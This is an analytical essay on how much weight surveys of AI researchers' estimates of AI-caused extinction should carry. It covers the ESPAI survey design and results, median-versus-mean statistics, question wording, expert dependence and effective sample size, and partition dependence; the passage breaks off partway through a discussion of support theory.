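# How much evidential weight surveys of AI researchers' extinction estimates should carry

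## The surveys and what researchers answered

Since 2016, several teams have surveyed AI researchers about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or an outcome about as bad. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The typical answer has been about 5%. The paper on the 2016 round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on its methods.

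People disagree over how much weight the 5% should carry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, describes AI researchers' predictions as "one important piece of the puzzle" but not a reliable guide to the truth, because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop but are not experts in forecasting. Some critics go further and hold that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for such predictions.

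The surveys are a form of expert elicitation, the practice of using a set procedure to obtain probabilities or quantities from specialists where data are lacking. Insurers can calculate the rate of house fires from past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Respondents instead give a subjective probability, a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how strongly they believe the event will happen. Two well-informed people can give very different subjective probabilities for the same event without either making an arithmetic error.

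Analysts mostly summarise these thousands of numbers with two statistics, the median and the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%. If the most worried researcher had said 12% instead of 82%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would drop to 6%. Answers to the extinction questions in ESPAI follow a similar pattern, with many small numbers and some very large ones, and their means are about two to three times their medians.

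### How AI Impacts ran the survey

The newest published ESPAI data are from October 2023. AI Impacts has also run the 2024 round, but its FAQ, dated 31 October 2025, still listed the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the human comparison.

For the 2023 round, the organisers tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI), the type of venue where most machine learning research appears, or in a leading journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. One co-authored paper was enough to qualify, even if it had nothing to do with safety or the long-run effects of AI. The organisers collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but about 1,600 of the addresses failed. At least one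 question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15% of those with a working address.

The 2022 round was much smaller. It covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and AI Impacts contacted a random half of the authors because it was sharing the address list with another survey team; 738 responded. The 2023 round was, as far as its organisers knew, the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though O'Donovan and colleagues have since published one that is 53% larger.

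The team first tested payment by offering $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Respondents could take the money as a gift card or a prepaid card, or give it to charity. The team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention extinction, to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about it.

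The money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both also fund work on reducing AI risk. AI Impacts denies that this shaped the results. It paid much of the money to respondents to reduce bias, and it says that funding for such surveys has been easy to find.

The questionnaire had too many questions to answer in fifteen minutes, so each respondent saw a random selection. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. The people who answered any one question are therefore a fair sample of all the respondents, though not necessarily of all AI researchers. Random assignment also makes it possible to test the effect of wording. If two random groups see different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible.

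Of the 2,778 respondents, 655 answered the question about extinction within 100 years, and the others received a related version of it. This design has misled some readers, because the counts can make it look as if three quarters of respondents skipped the question. AI Impacts reports that 97% of respondents answered one type of question that mentions extinction and 95% answered another.

### The four questions of 2023

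One of these questions went to every respondent. They had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

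Each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction. About half gave a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A quarter gave a probability for the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter answered the first question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

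The phrase about disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose any real say over what happens to them. "Extinction-level outcome" is a convenient name for extinction and disempowerment together. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to capture every scenario that amounts to the end of humanity, including those in which some people live on. It concedes that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% is for literal extinction, and that there are signs the share may be low. Some respondents wrote comments about other kinds of disaster. A headline that announces "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore misstates what respondents were asked.

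The medians and shares in the table are from Grace and colleagues, and the exact means for the extinction questions are from AI Impacts' results page for the project, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
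| Inability to control AI causes an extinction-level outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 10% in the third row represents much less than a doubling of the risk from the 5% median for the general question in the second row. On the general question, 47% of the answers were already 10% or higher. Since no more than half the answers can lie above the median, at most about 3% of respondents can have said 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%. Researchers, like most people, answered in round numbers, so almost no answers fall between 5% and 10%. If about 3% of respondents had said 10% instead of 5%, the median for the general question would have doubled too.

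On the loss-of-control question, 51% of respondents said 10% or more, just enough to bring the median to at least 10%. The two groups differ by four percentage points, which could well be chance in samples of this size. The difference would also be strange as a considered judgement, because a catastrophe through loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe and cannot be likelier than AI catastrophe overall.

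The means add information that the medians leave out. Kauk notes that answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%. The lower half of respondents gave 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%, and the upper half must have averaged more than 27%. A large part of the profession thinks the risk is small or negligible, and another large part thinks it is many times greater than 5%. A reader who knew only the median would wrongly conclude that the profession agrees on a small risk.

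The medians for the question with five outcomes call for similar caution. From best outcome to worst, they are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%. The means are 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, which add up to 100%. Each respondent's answers also had to add up to 100%, so no respondent could have given the five medians as their answers. Each median is the middle answer for one outcome, and the five may come from different people.

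Optimists as well as pessimists gave worrying answers. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists still put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome. Among those who leaned towards bad outcomes, 59% put at least 5% on an extremely good one. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both universities and industry. It was also 5% for people who graduated in North America or Europe, but 10% for those who graduated in Asia. This is fairly good evidence that concern about extinction is not confined to a small faction in the field, and AI Impacts regards showing this as one of the main uses of the survey. The claim that nobody who works on AI is worried is false, whether or not 5% is an accurate forecast.

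Other researchers have since reused the general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a study at Harvard University that put an adapted version to people attending an event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap between this and the researchers' answers to factors including the self-selected audience, a change from typed numbers to preset ranges, and more than two years of further progress in AI. Kauk put the original wording to 241 large language models from 33 developers and obtained a median of 10.0%, with far less spread than among the researchers. Neither figure is much of a check on the 5%, because people who attend an event on existential risk are an unusual group, and language models learn from human writing, so their answers may largely echo it.

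### What changed between 2016 and 2023

AI Impacts has kept nearly all of its questions the same from round to round, so the answers can be compared over time. The following figures are from Grace and colleagues.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" outcome from HLMI | 20% | 10% | 10% |
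| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The first row is the one people remember, and AI Impacts cites its consistency as a sign that the result is sound. The median answers to the extinction questions were also stable. In 2022, 149 people answered the general version, with a median of 5%, and 162 answered the loss-of-control version, with a median of 10%. A year later, far larger groups gave the same medians. The wider pool in 2023 made little difference, since respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held views very similar to those of the whole sample.

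Still, the median can stay the same while opinion shifts substantially. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. In 2023 only 38% did, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The median was 5% both times because answers cluster at round numbers, which leaves the same gap that separates the 5% and the 10% in the 2023 results. The 2022 median would have been 10% if about two percentage points more of the respondents had answered 10% or higher.

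Researchers' fears on this question also shrank somewhat between the two rounds, which is surprising given what happened in that time. ChatGPT launched, two widely publicised open letters warned about the dangers of AI, politicians paid the subject a great deal of attention, and researchers' combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer. The average probability of extreme outcomes, both good and bad, fell somewhat too. The record from 2016 to 2023 therefore supports a looser statement than "researchers have always said 5%". In every round the median respondent gave the danger a probability of a few percent or more, but how far the other answers spread above that figure varied.

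### What other surveys found

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier poll that asked experts a similar question in 2012 and 2013. Respondents saw about a one in three chance that the arrival of machine intelligence at and beyond the human level would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The two corresponding means in the 2023 ESPAI add up to 27%, which is roughly in line, but most of that total came from "bad" rather than "extremely bad" outcomes.

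The survey most comparable to ESPAI suggests that 5% should not be treated as a fixed estimate. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences AI Impacts used in 2022, and offered them the same five outcomes. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median was 2% for an extremely bad outcome and 20% for an extremely good one, the latter the same as in the 2016 ESPAI. Similar researchers answering much the same question therefore gave median estimates for an extremely bad outcome of 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. Sampling and differences between the questionnaires may explain the dip, or opinion may have dipped and recovered. Either way, anyone who cites the surveys should allow for differences of this size between competent surveys.

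In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the branch of AI that deals with language. They asked respondents whether they agreed that it is "plausible" for the decisions of AI systems to cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", but did not ask for a probability. The target population was 6,323 people, and 327 took part. Of these, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

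This result may be compatible with ESPAI, where 58% of respondents in 2023 put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome. Someone who thinks the chance is 3% might or might not call it plausible, and the answers don't show how respondents used the word. The linguistics survey also set its bar at nuclear war, which is lower than extinction and should have made agreement easier, but it counted only catastrophes that follow from decisions by AI systems, not from AI advances in general, and only those this century. Still, a majority in one part of the field was unwilling to endorse even the word "plausible". That is useful context for ESPAI's 5% median, because a median can make a field seem to agree about the danger more than it does. In smaller panels with a more structured procedure, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts also gave a lower median than in ESPAI,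 though for a narrower event.

More recent work has mostly covered other questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. The bar for catastrophe was far lower than for the outcomes in ESPAI: examples were more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses on that scale. The result therefore has no direct bearing on the probability of extinction.

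In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of those who answered a question about the pace of AI over the next five years said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). The two surveys used different questions, so the difference is not a measured trend, but it gives some reason to doubt that the October 2023 answers still describe what the field believes.

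## What it means for a survey answer to be evidence

A survey of AI researchers can support two different claims, that the researchers hold a certain belief, such as that the chance of an extinction-level outcome is about 5%, and that this belief is near the truth. A perfect poll of physicians in 1700 would have shown that they believed in bloodletting, but it would not have shown that bloodletting worked.

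Katja Grace, who has led every round of ESPAI, defends it in the AI Impacts FAQ largely as evidence of what researchers believe. She argues that the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured if nobody in the field worried about extinction, but the survey shows that some researchers do. She would often rather see the exact numbers prompt urgent, more dedicated analysis than see anyone act on them.

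Her narrower claim holds even on the very implausible assumption that everyone who did not reply thought the risk was zero. In 2023, 38% of respondents, or about 1,000 researchers, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. They alone make up between 5% and 6% of the roughly 18,500 researchers with a working address.

What researchers believe is also some evidence about the risk itself. If finding that all researchers were unworried would have been a reason to lower one's estimate, then finding that many are worried is a reason to raise it, if only slightly. Someone can reject this by holding that researchers' opinions carry no information about the risk, but then they must also accept that finding no worried researchers would not have been a reason to lower the estimate.

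### How far a result should move an estimate

The evidential weight of a survey result is how far it should move a reasonable person's probability for the event. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the result if a hypothesis is true divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so throwing one gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of loading. Any other number gives a ratio of 4/5, which counts slightly against it.

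The ratio multiplies the odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

A player who thinks it 20% likely that the die is loaded starts at odds of 1 to 4. One six doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of one third.

The survey works the same way, though the numbers are much less certain. Suppose that someone who understood AI and its politics far better than anyone now does would put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at either 10% (the risk is high) or 0.1% (the risk is low). A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, so her own probability for the outcome is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%. She then learns that the median researcher said 5%. She thinks the chance of getting a median of about 5% is 60% if the risk is high and 30% if it is low. The likelihood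 ratio is therefore 2, so her odds on a high risk rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and her probability for the outcome rises to about 3.4%.

Her estimate rises because the survey result was more likely if the risk is high than if it is low. She doesn't adopt the researchers' 5% or average it with her own estimate. A ratio of 10 would have raised her estimate to 7.2%, above the survey's median, and a ratio of 1 would have left it at 2.1%.

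Some critics think the ratio is close to 1. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a caldera-forming eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano within 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If AI researchers arrive at 5% in the same way, they would also say 5% in a world where AI was safe, so their answer is no evidence of danger. titotal concludes that such estimates are more likely to confuse than to inform. The example shows that a person can reach 5% without knowing anything about the subject, but not that researchers did so. A habit of saying 5% also doesn't by itself explain why nearly half of those who answered the general extinction question said 10%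 or more.

Nobody can calculate the two probabilities behind the ratio for a survey like this. Good, who had law courts in mind, thought that people could often judge the ratio more easily than its two parts. But the philosopher Ian Hacking doubted that equal likelihood ratios are always equally strong evidence in different applications. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) takes up this doubt and argues that proper calibration can solve the problem. The ratio for the die comes from known frequencies, while the ratio for the survey comes from a guess about what researchers would have said in a world that no one has observed.

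### Why 2,778 answers are not 2,778 observations

The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. I. J. Good estimated that the smallest weight of evidence human judgement can perceive is a ratio of about 5/4. If each researcher's answer carried only that much weight and the answers were independent, a hundred of them would together give a ratio of about five billion, enough to overwhelm almost any doubt. No one believes the survey has settled the matter, so either each answer carries almost no weight or the answers are far from independent.

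In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the papers of three equally able classmates. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other. The student has more reason to trust the answer that two classmates gave, unless Chad copied from Beth. In that case, the student has no more reason to trust their answer than Anna's.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved a more general version. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for their joint agreement is the ratio for X's belief alone, multiplied by

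P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

This second factor is all the evidence that Y adds. If Y is equally likely to go along with X whether H is true or false, the factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. This is true even if Y goes along with X only 40% of the time.

AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments, even if they probably don't copy one another's probabilities. Goldman notes that two people in one field very often owe their opinions to a common third party, even if neither has influenced the other. titotal describes how a prominent thinker's offhand estimate of 5% can become the moderate position in a community, though an offhand 0.1% might have done so just as easily. ESPAI may have had a similar effect, since its first median of 5% was widely publicised before the later rounds.

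Some dispute that dependent opinions count for nothing. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, to whom Barnett is replying, points out that Chad may have checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least made sure that she is good at logic, in which case his agreement would add something. *When experts disagree* (2006) also denies that Goldman's principle is true in general and holds that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey's point is easy to accept for the survey. A researcher who has tested the common arguments adds more than one who has merely absorbed them, so dependence is a matter of degree.

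A simple formula shows how much the degree matters. Split each researcher's error into a part that all researchers share and a part that is the researcher's own. Averaging makes the individual parts cancel out, but it leaves the shared part untouched. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two researchers, which in this picture is the fraction of the error variance that they share. If each researcher's error has variance σ², the average of n answers has an error variance of σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n). The average of m independent answers has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

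m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 2,778 answers and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about 10.

| Average correlation between errors (r) | Effective size of 100 answers | Effective size of 2,778 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The effective size cannot exceed 1/r, however many people respond. At a correlation of 0.1, increasing the number of respondents from 100 to 2,778 adds less than one independent opinion. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the same formula for experts who give probabilities for a yes-or-no event. In one of Kahn's examples, two slightly overconfident experts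 give 70% and 80% to an event that had even odds beforehand. The right combined probability is 76% if their forecasts are almost perfectly correlated, but if they are independent it rises to 88%, higher than either forecast, because each expert has separate grounds.

The formula assumes that all respondents have errors of the same typical size, that the analyst takes a plain mean, and that the errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Kahn's version also requires equal correlation between every pair of experts, equally good calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen) and a bell-shaped distribution of the log-odds, and it removes any known bias first. None of this fits ESPAI closely. Its headline figure is a median and its answers are very lopsided, so the effective size of 10 illustrates scale and is not a measurement. The formula also leaves out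 consistent bias. If every researcher overstates the risk by four percentage points, so does the mean, however large the survey is.

No one knows r for extinction estimates, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answers. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured it in other fields with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows. They recorded whether each expert's guess was above or below the true value, then calculated how strongly the directions of the experts' errors were correlated. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts in a dispersion study for American and European nuclear authorities, and 0.32 among five investment managers who estimated Dutch office rents. They could reject independence in only about half of all their panels, though the test had little power on panels with few seed questions. These figures do not apply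 directly to a survey of thousands, but they suggest that 0.1 is a reasonable assumption and not an especially pessimistic one.

Wide disagreement among AI researchers is as much a sign of individual error as of individual insight. By Barnett's test, one opinion depends completely on another only if knowing the other lets you predict it with certainty. The researchers' answers run from 0% to 100%, so nobody could predict one from another, and they pass this test for not being completely dependent. But a die roll is also unpredictable, and it carries no information about AI. Grace herself observes that researchers who differ this much must each be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group's combined judgement could still be good.

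The small effective sample limits the answers only as evidence about the risk itself. Each answer counts almost in full as evidence of what researchers believe, and the sampling error on the 38% is about two percentage points either way. Asking different kinds of people may reveal more about the risk than asking more people of the same kind. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgements differ most from the others', sometimes even if that person is less skilled.

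### From the survey to the risk

The step from "researchers say 5%" to "the risk is somewhere near 5%" needs four premises.

1. Respondents report a stable belief about a definite event. This fails if small changes of wording produce very different numbers, if respondents have different events in mind, or if they had no opinion until the question made them invent one.
2. Respondents resemble the field. This fails if worried researchers reply more readily than unworried ones, or less readily.
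3. The field has relevant knowledge. This fails if knowing how to build AI systems gives no advantage in foreseeing what they will do to humanity, or if the whole field shares a bias.
4. Combining the answers keeps that knowledge. This fails if a few respondents know far more than the rest and the method ignores the difference, or if shared errors survive the averaging.

Stable answers and representative respondents are enough to support the claim about belief, but the claim about truth needs all four premises. If a premise holds only in part, that will usually bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1 without making the survey worthless.

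Giving each of the four premises a probability and multiplying can understate the chance that all of them hold, because the premises are correlated. People who know a subject well, for example, are also likelier to have stable opinions about it. titotal recounts a forecast that went wrong this way. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the Republican primaries and multiplied to get a 2% chance of the nomination, which Trump then won. Silver had probably overlooked that a candidate who survives one stage is likelier to survive the next.

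Even if combining answers works as intended, it guarantees less than the phrase "wisdom of crowds" suggests. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its pooled judgement has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member. They reanalysed an experiment on sports betting and found that the bettors were biased and the crowd was not particularly accurate, but that it still beat its members. A pooled answer from AI researchers is very likely better than that of one researcher chosen at random, but it could still be far from the truth.

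### When a layperson should defer

Goldman rejects the philosopher John Hardwig's claim that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. He argues that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have grounds to think those reasons are good. He lists five sources of such grounds: the arguments experts give, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

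ESPAI gives readers little argument to evaluate, because its headline result is a set of numbers without the reasoning behind them. A reader cannot see whether the researcher who said 1% has an answer to the one who said 50%. Agreement among researchers is evidence only to the extent that they reached their estimates independently, and they don't agree much anyway.

Credentials are better evidence of expertise, but respondents' publications at leading conferences show that they can do machine learning research, not that they can estimate the risk of extinction. On Goldman's account, an expert has a substantial body of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions, so knowing somewhat more than the public is not enough. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert only knows the evidence and the main arguments well. Many researchers may not meet even this standard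 on extinction, as only about one in ten respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

Goldman illustrates the problem of interests with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug company sponsors. AI researchers have reasons to lean either way. Their careers depend on the public tolerating AI, but a technology that could end humanity is also an important one to work on. The median estimates are equal in universities and industry, which is mild evidence that employers' interests do not drive the answers, but no evidence against a bias shared by the whole field, which Goldman considers much harder for an outsider to detect.

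How far a reader should defer to a survey also depends on what they already know. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who has weighed the evidence correctly should still shift towards the view of an equally reliable person who has weighed it differently. Barnett points out that almost everyone can accept that other people's opinions count for something when a person has no other evidence. A minister with no view on AI is close to that position and should let the survey move her somewhat. A specialist who has studied the arguments and puts the risk at 0.1% can reasonably ask whether the respondents have considered anything that he has not.

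Goldman thinks that track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. People who keep getting such predictions right earn trust on questions that others can't yet judge. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check them, and if it doesn't, that won't show that a forecast of 5% was wrong, since it gave survival 95%. A layperson can only check how the same researchers did on nearer questions, such as when a machine would first manage a particular task.

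## How the wording of the question moves the answer

Researchers can report a stable belief about an event only if they know which event a question refers to. Most ESPAI risk questions concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Extinction is fairly definite, but two researchers who expect exactly the same future can disagree about whether it counts as disempowerment.

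Suppose AI systems come to run every government and company, nobody can take the power back, and people live long and comfortable lives. The loss of power is permanent, but whether it is severe depends on how much a respondent values self-rule. If a small group instead uses AI to set up a permanent dictatorship, almost everyone loses power for good, but the rulers are human, so the species arguably has not lost it. If terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills 99% of people, and the survivors rebuild over several thousand years, the disaster doesn't count because it isn't permanent, though it would be the worst event in history. If the virus killed everyone, respondents could still disagree about whether AI or the terrorists had caused the extinction.

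Borderline cases of "severe disempowerment" matter because some of them may be much more likely than extinction. Two researchers might both put 1% on extinction and 9% on a comfortable world run by AI. Asked for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, the one who counts that world as severe disempowerment would answer 10% and the other 1%, though they disagree only about what the term means.

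The phrase was meant to be clearer than the wording of the 2016 survey, which asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explains that she added explicit questions about extinction because that label seemed ambiguous in retrospect. The new answers were about as high as the old ones, which she took as a sign that researchers had not been applying the label to lesser disasters. But the new wording is also ambiguous, because it combines "extinction" with "disempowerment". AI Impacts warns that the two words may bring to mind different causes, and adds that AI researchers seem, anecdotally, to worry more about other things than about extinction. A government that takes the 5% as the chance of everyone dying could prepare for the wrong disaster. Asking about the two outcomes separately would solve much of the problem, but ESPAI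 had not done so by 2023.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the questions specify no mechanism and don't make clear what the AI could do or when. Respondents do have to fill these gaps themselves. But a question about the total risk has to leave the mechanism open, because a question about one mechanism would measure only part of the risk.

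Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complains in the same article that respondents had to assume in some questions that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher takes for granted. Among the risk questions, only the one with five outcomes includes this assumption. A researcher might think there is a 60% chance that HLMI will ever be built and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it is. She then puts the chance of such an outcome from HLMI at 3%, so quoting her 5% without the condition overstates her view. The explicit extinction questions don't include this assumption, and the answers to them were higher on average.

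### When the part seems likelier than the whole

In both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate for catastrophe through loss of control (10%) was higher than the median for AI catastrophe of any kind (5%), even though the second category includes the first. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offers two possible explanations, noise and the representativeness heuristic, which is the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. For example, a flood from a burst dam can seem more likely than a flood of any kind because it is easier to imagine.

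Grace suggests that the difference between the two results is noise. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the median was close to the gap between answers of 5% and 10%, so a few different responses could have moved it from one to the other.

This is a good explanation of why the median doubled. It is a weaker explanation of why the loss-of-control answers were higher at all. Since AI Impacts formed the groups at random, any difference too large for chance must come from the wording. The means are a better test than the medians because they don't jump between round numbers. In 2023 they were 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for the general question. The standard deviations were 26 and 23 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference is

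√(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The actual difference of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a hundred surveys. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points in the same direction, but only about 150 people answered each question, so it could have been chance.

The wording probably raised the answers a little. The representativeness heuristic may be one reason, since an AI escaping control is the standard AI disaster in fiction. Respondents may also have read "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" as assuming the inability and asking only whether extinction would follow. The chance of extinction once control is lost can easily be higher than the overall chance of extinction from AI, so someone who read the question this way could answer 10% without contradicting themselves.

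The mean estimate for the next 100 years was 14.4%, which is lower than the 16.2% for the question with no time limit, as it should be. Taken literally, the two means put almost 90% of the risk in the next 100 years. Researchers may believe that, or many of them may have paid little attention to the time limit.

### How the list of options affects the answer

People who have to divide 100% among several possibilities tend towards equal shares. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the analyst has divided up the possibilities. They suggest that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed event the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. They also point out that analysts have a lot of freedom in choosing the list.

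Suppose two people are asked how likely it is that next Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. One thinks of two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't, and starts from 1/2. The other thinks of seven days, each of which could be the hottest, and starts from 1/7. If both adjust too little from these starting points, the first will give a higher probability, even if they have seen the same weather forecast.

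ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of HLMI offers five outcomes, so equal shares would be 20% each. The general extinction question lists no outcomes, so the natural division is into two, extinction-level outcome or not, with equal shares of 50%. Partition dependence therefore predicts higher answers to the general question. In 2023 the mean answer to that question was 16.2%, compared with 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome.

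Logically, the gap should run the other way, because "extremely bad" outcomes should include every extinction-level outcome and perhaps some others, and assuming that HLMI will exist should raise the answer further. A respondent could coherently give the general extinction question the higher figure only by expecting a lot of danger from AI that falls short of HLMI, or by thinking that permanent disempowerment might not be extremely bad. Differences between respondents don't explain the gap either, since almost all of them answered both types of question. Within a single short survey, much the same people gave an average of 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and about 16.6% across the three extinction questions.

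A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judged probability as a mixture of the person's support for the event and an equal share. In its simplest form, with k options and a pull of strength w towards equal shares,

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1/k)

Suppose the 9% and 16.2% means reflect the same average belief, pulled toward an equal split among the possible answers. An equal split gives 20% for the extremely bad outcome, which is one of five, and 50% for the general question. The equal shares differ by 30 points and the mean answers by 7.2, so the weight on the equal share is w = 7.2/30 = 0.24. The average belief is then about 5.5%, lower than either mean. With ten outcomes instead of five, the same beliefs would have produced a mean of 6.6% for the extremely bad one.

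This calculation cannot describe every respondent. If everyone had a w of 0.24, nobody could have given less than 12% on the general question, but half of them gave 5% or less. Any drift must come mainly from a minority, perhaps people who say 50% when they have no idea. The 2022 results also fit the theory poorly, with means of 14% for an extremely bad outcome and 15.7% for the general question, a gap of only 1.7 points. A fixed habit of mind should have produced similar gaps in both years, and the small 2022 sample is probably not enough to explain the difference. The order of the questions may matter too, because the explicit extinction question came at the end of the survey, after respondents had been thinking about the future of AI.

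Partition dependence probably explains part of the gap, but only an experiment could show how much. AI Impacts could give one random group three outcomes and another group ten. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) proposes a way to analyse such data. It assumes that people want to report something close to what they believe while also staying noncommittal, and it gives conditions under which their beliefs can be inferred from their reports.

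Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) leads to a similar prediction by another route. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description gains support from whatever evidence and examples it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

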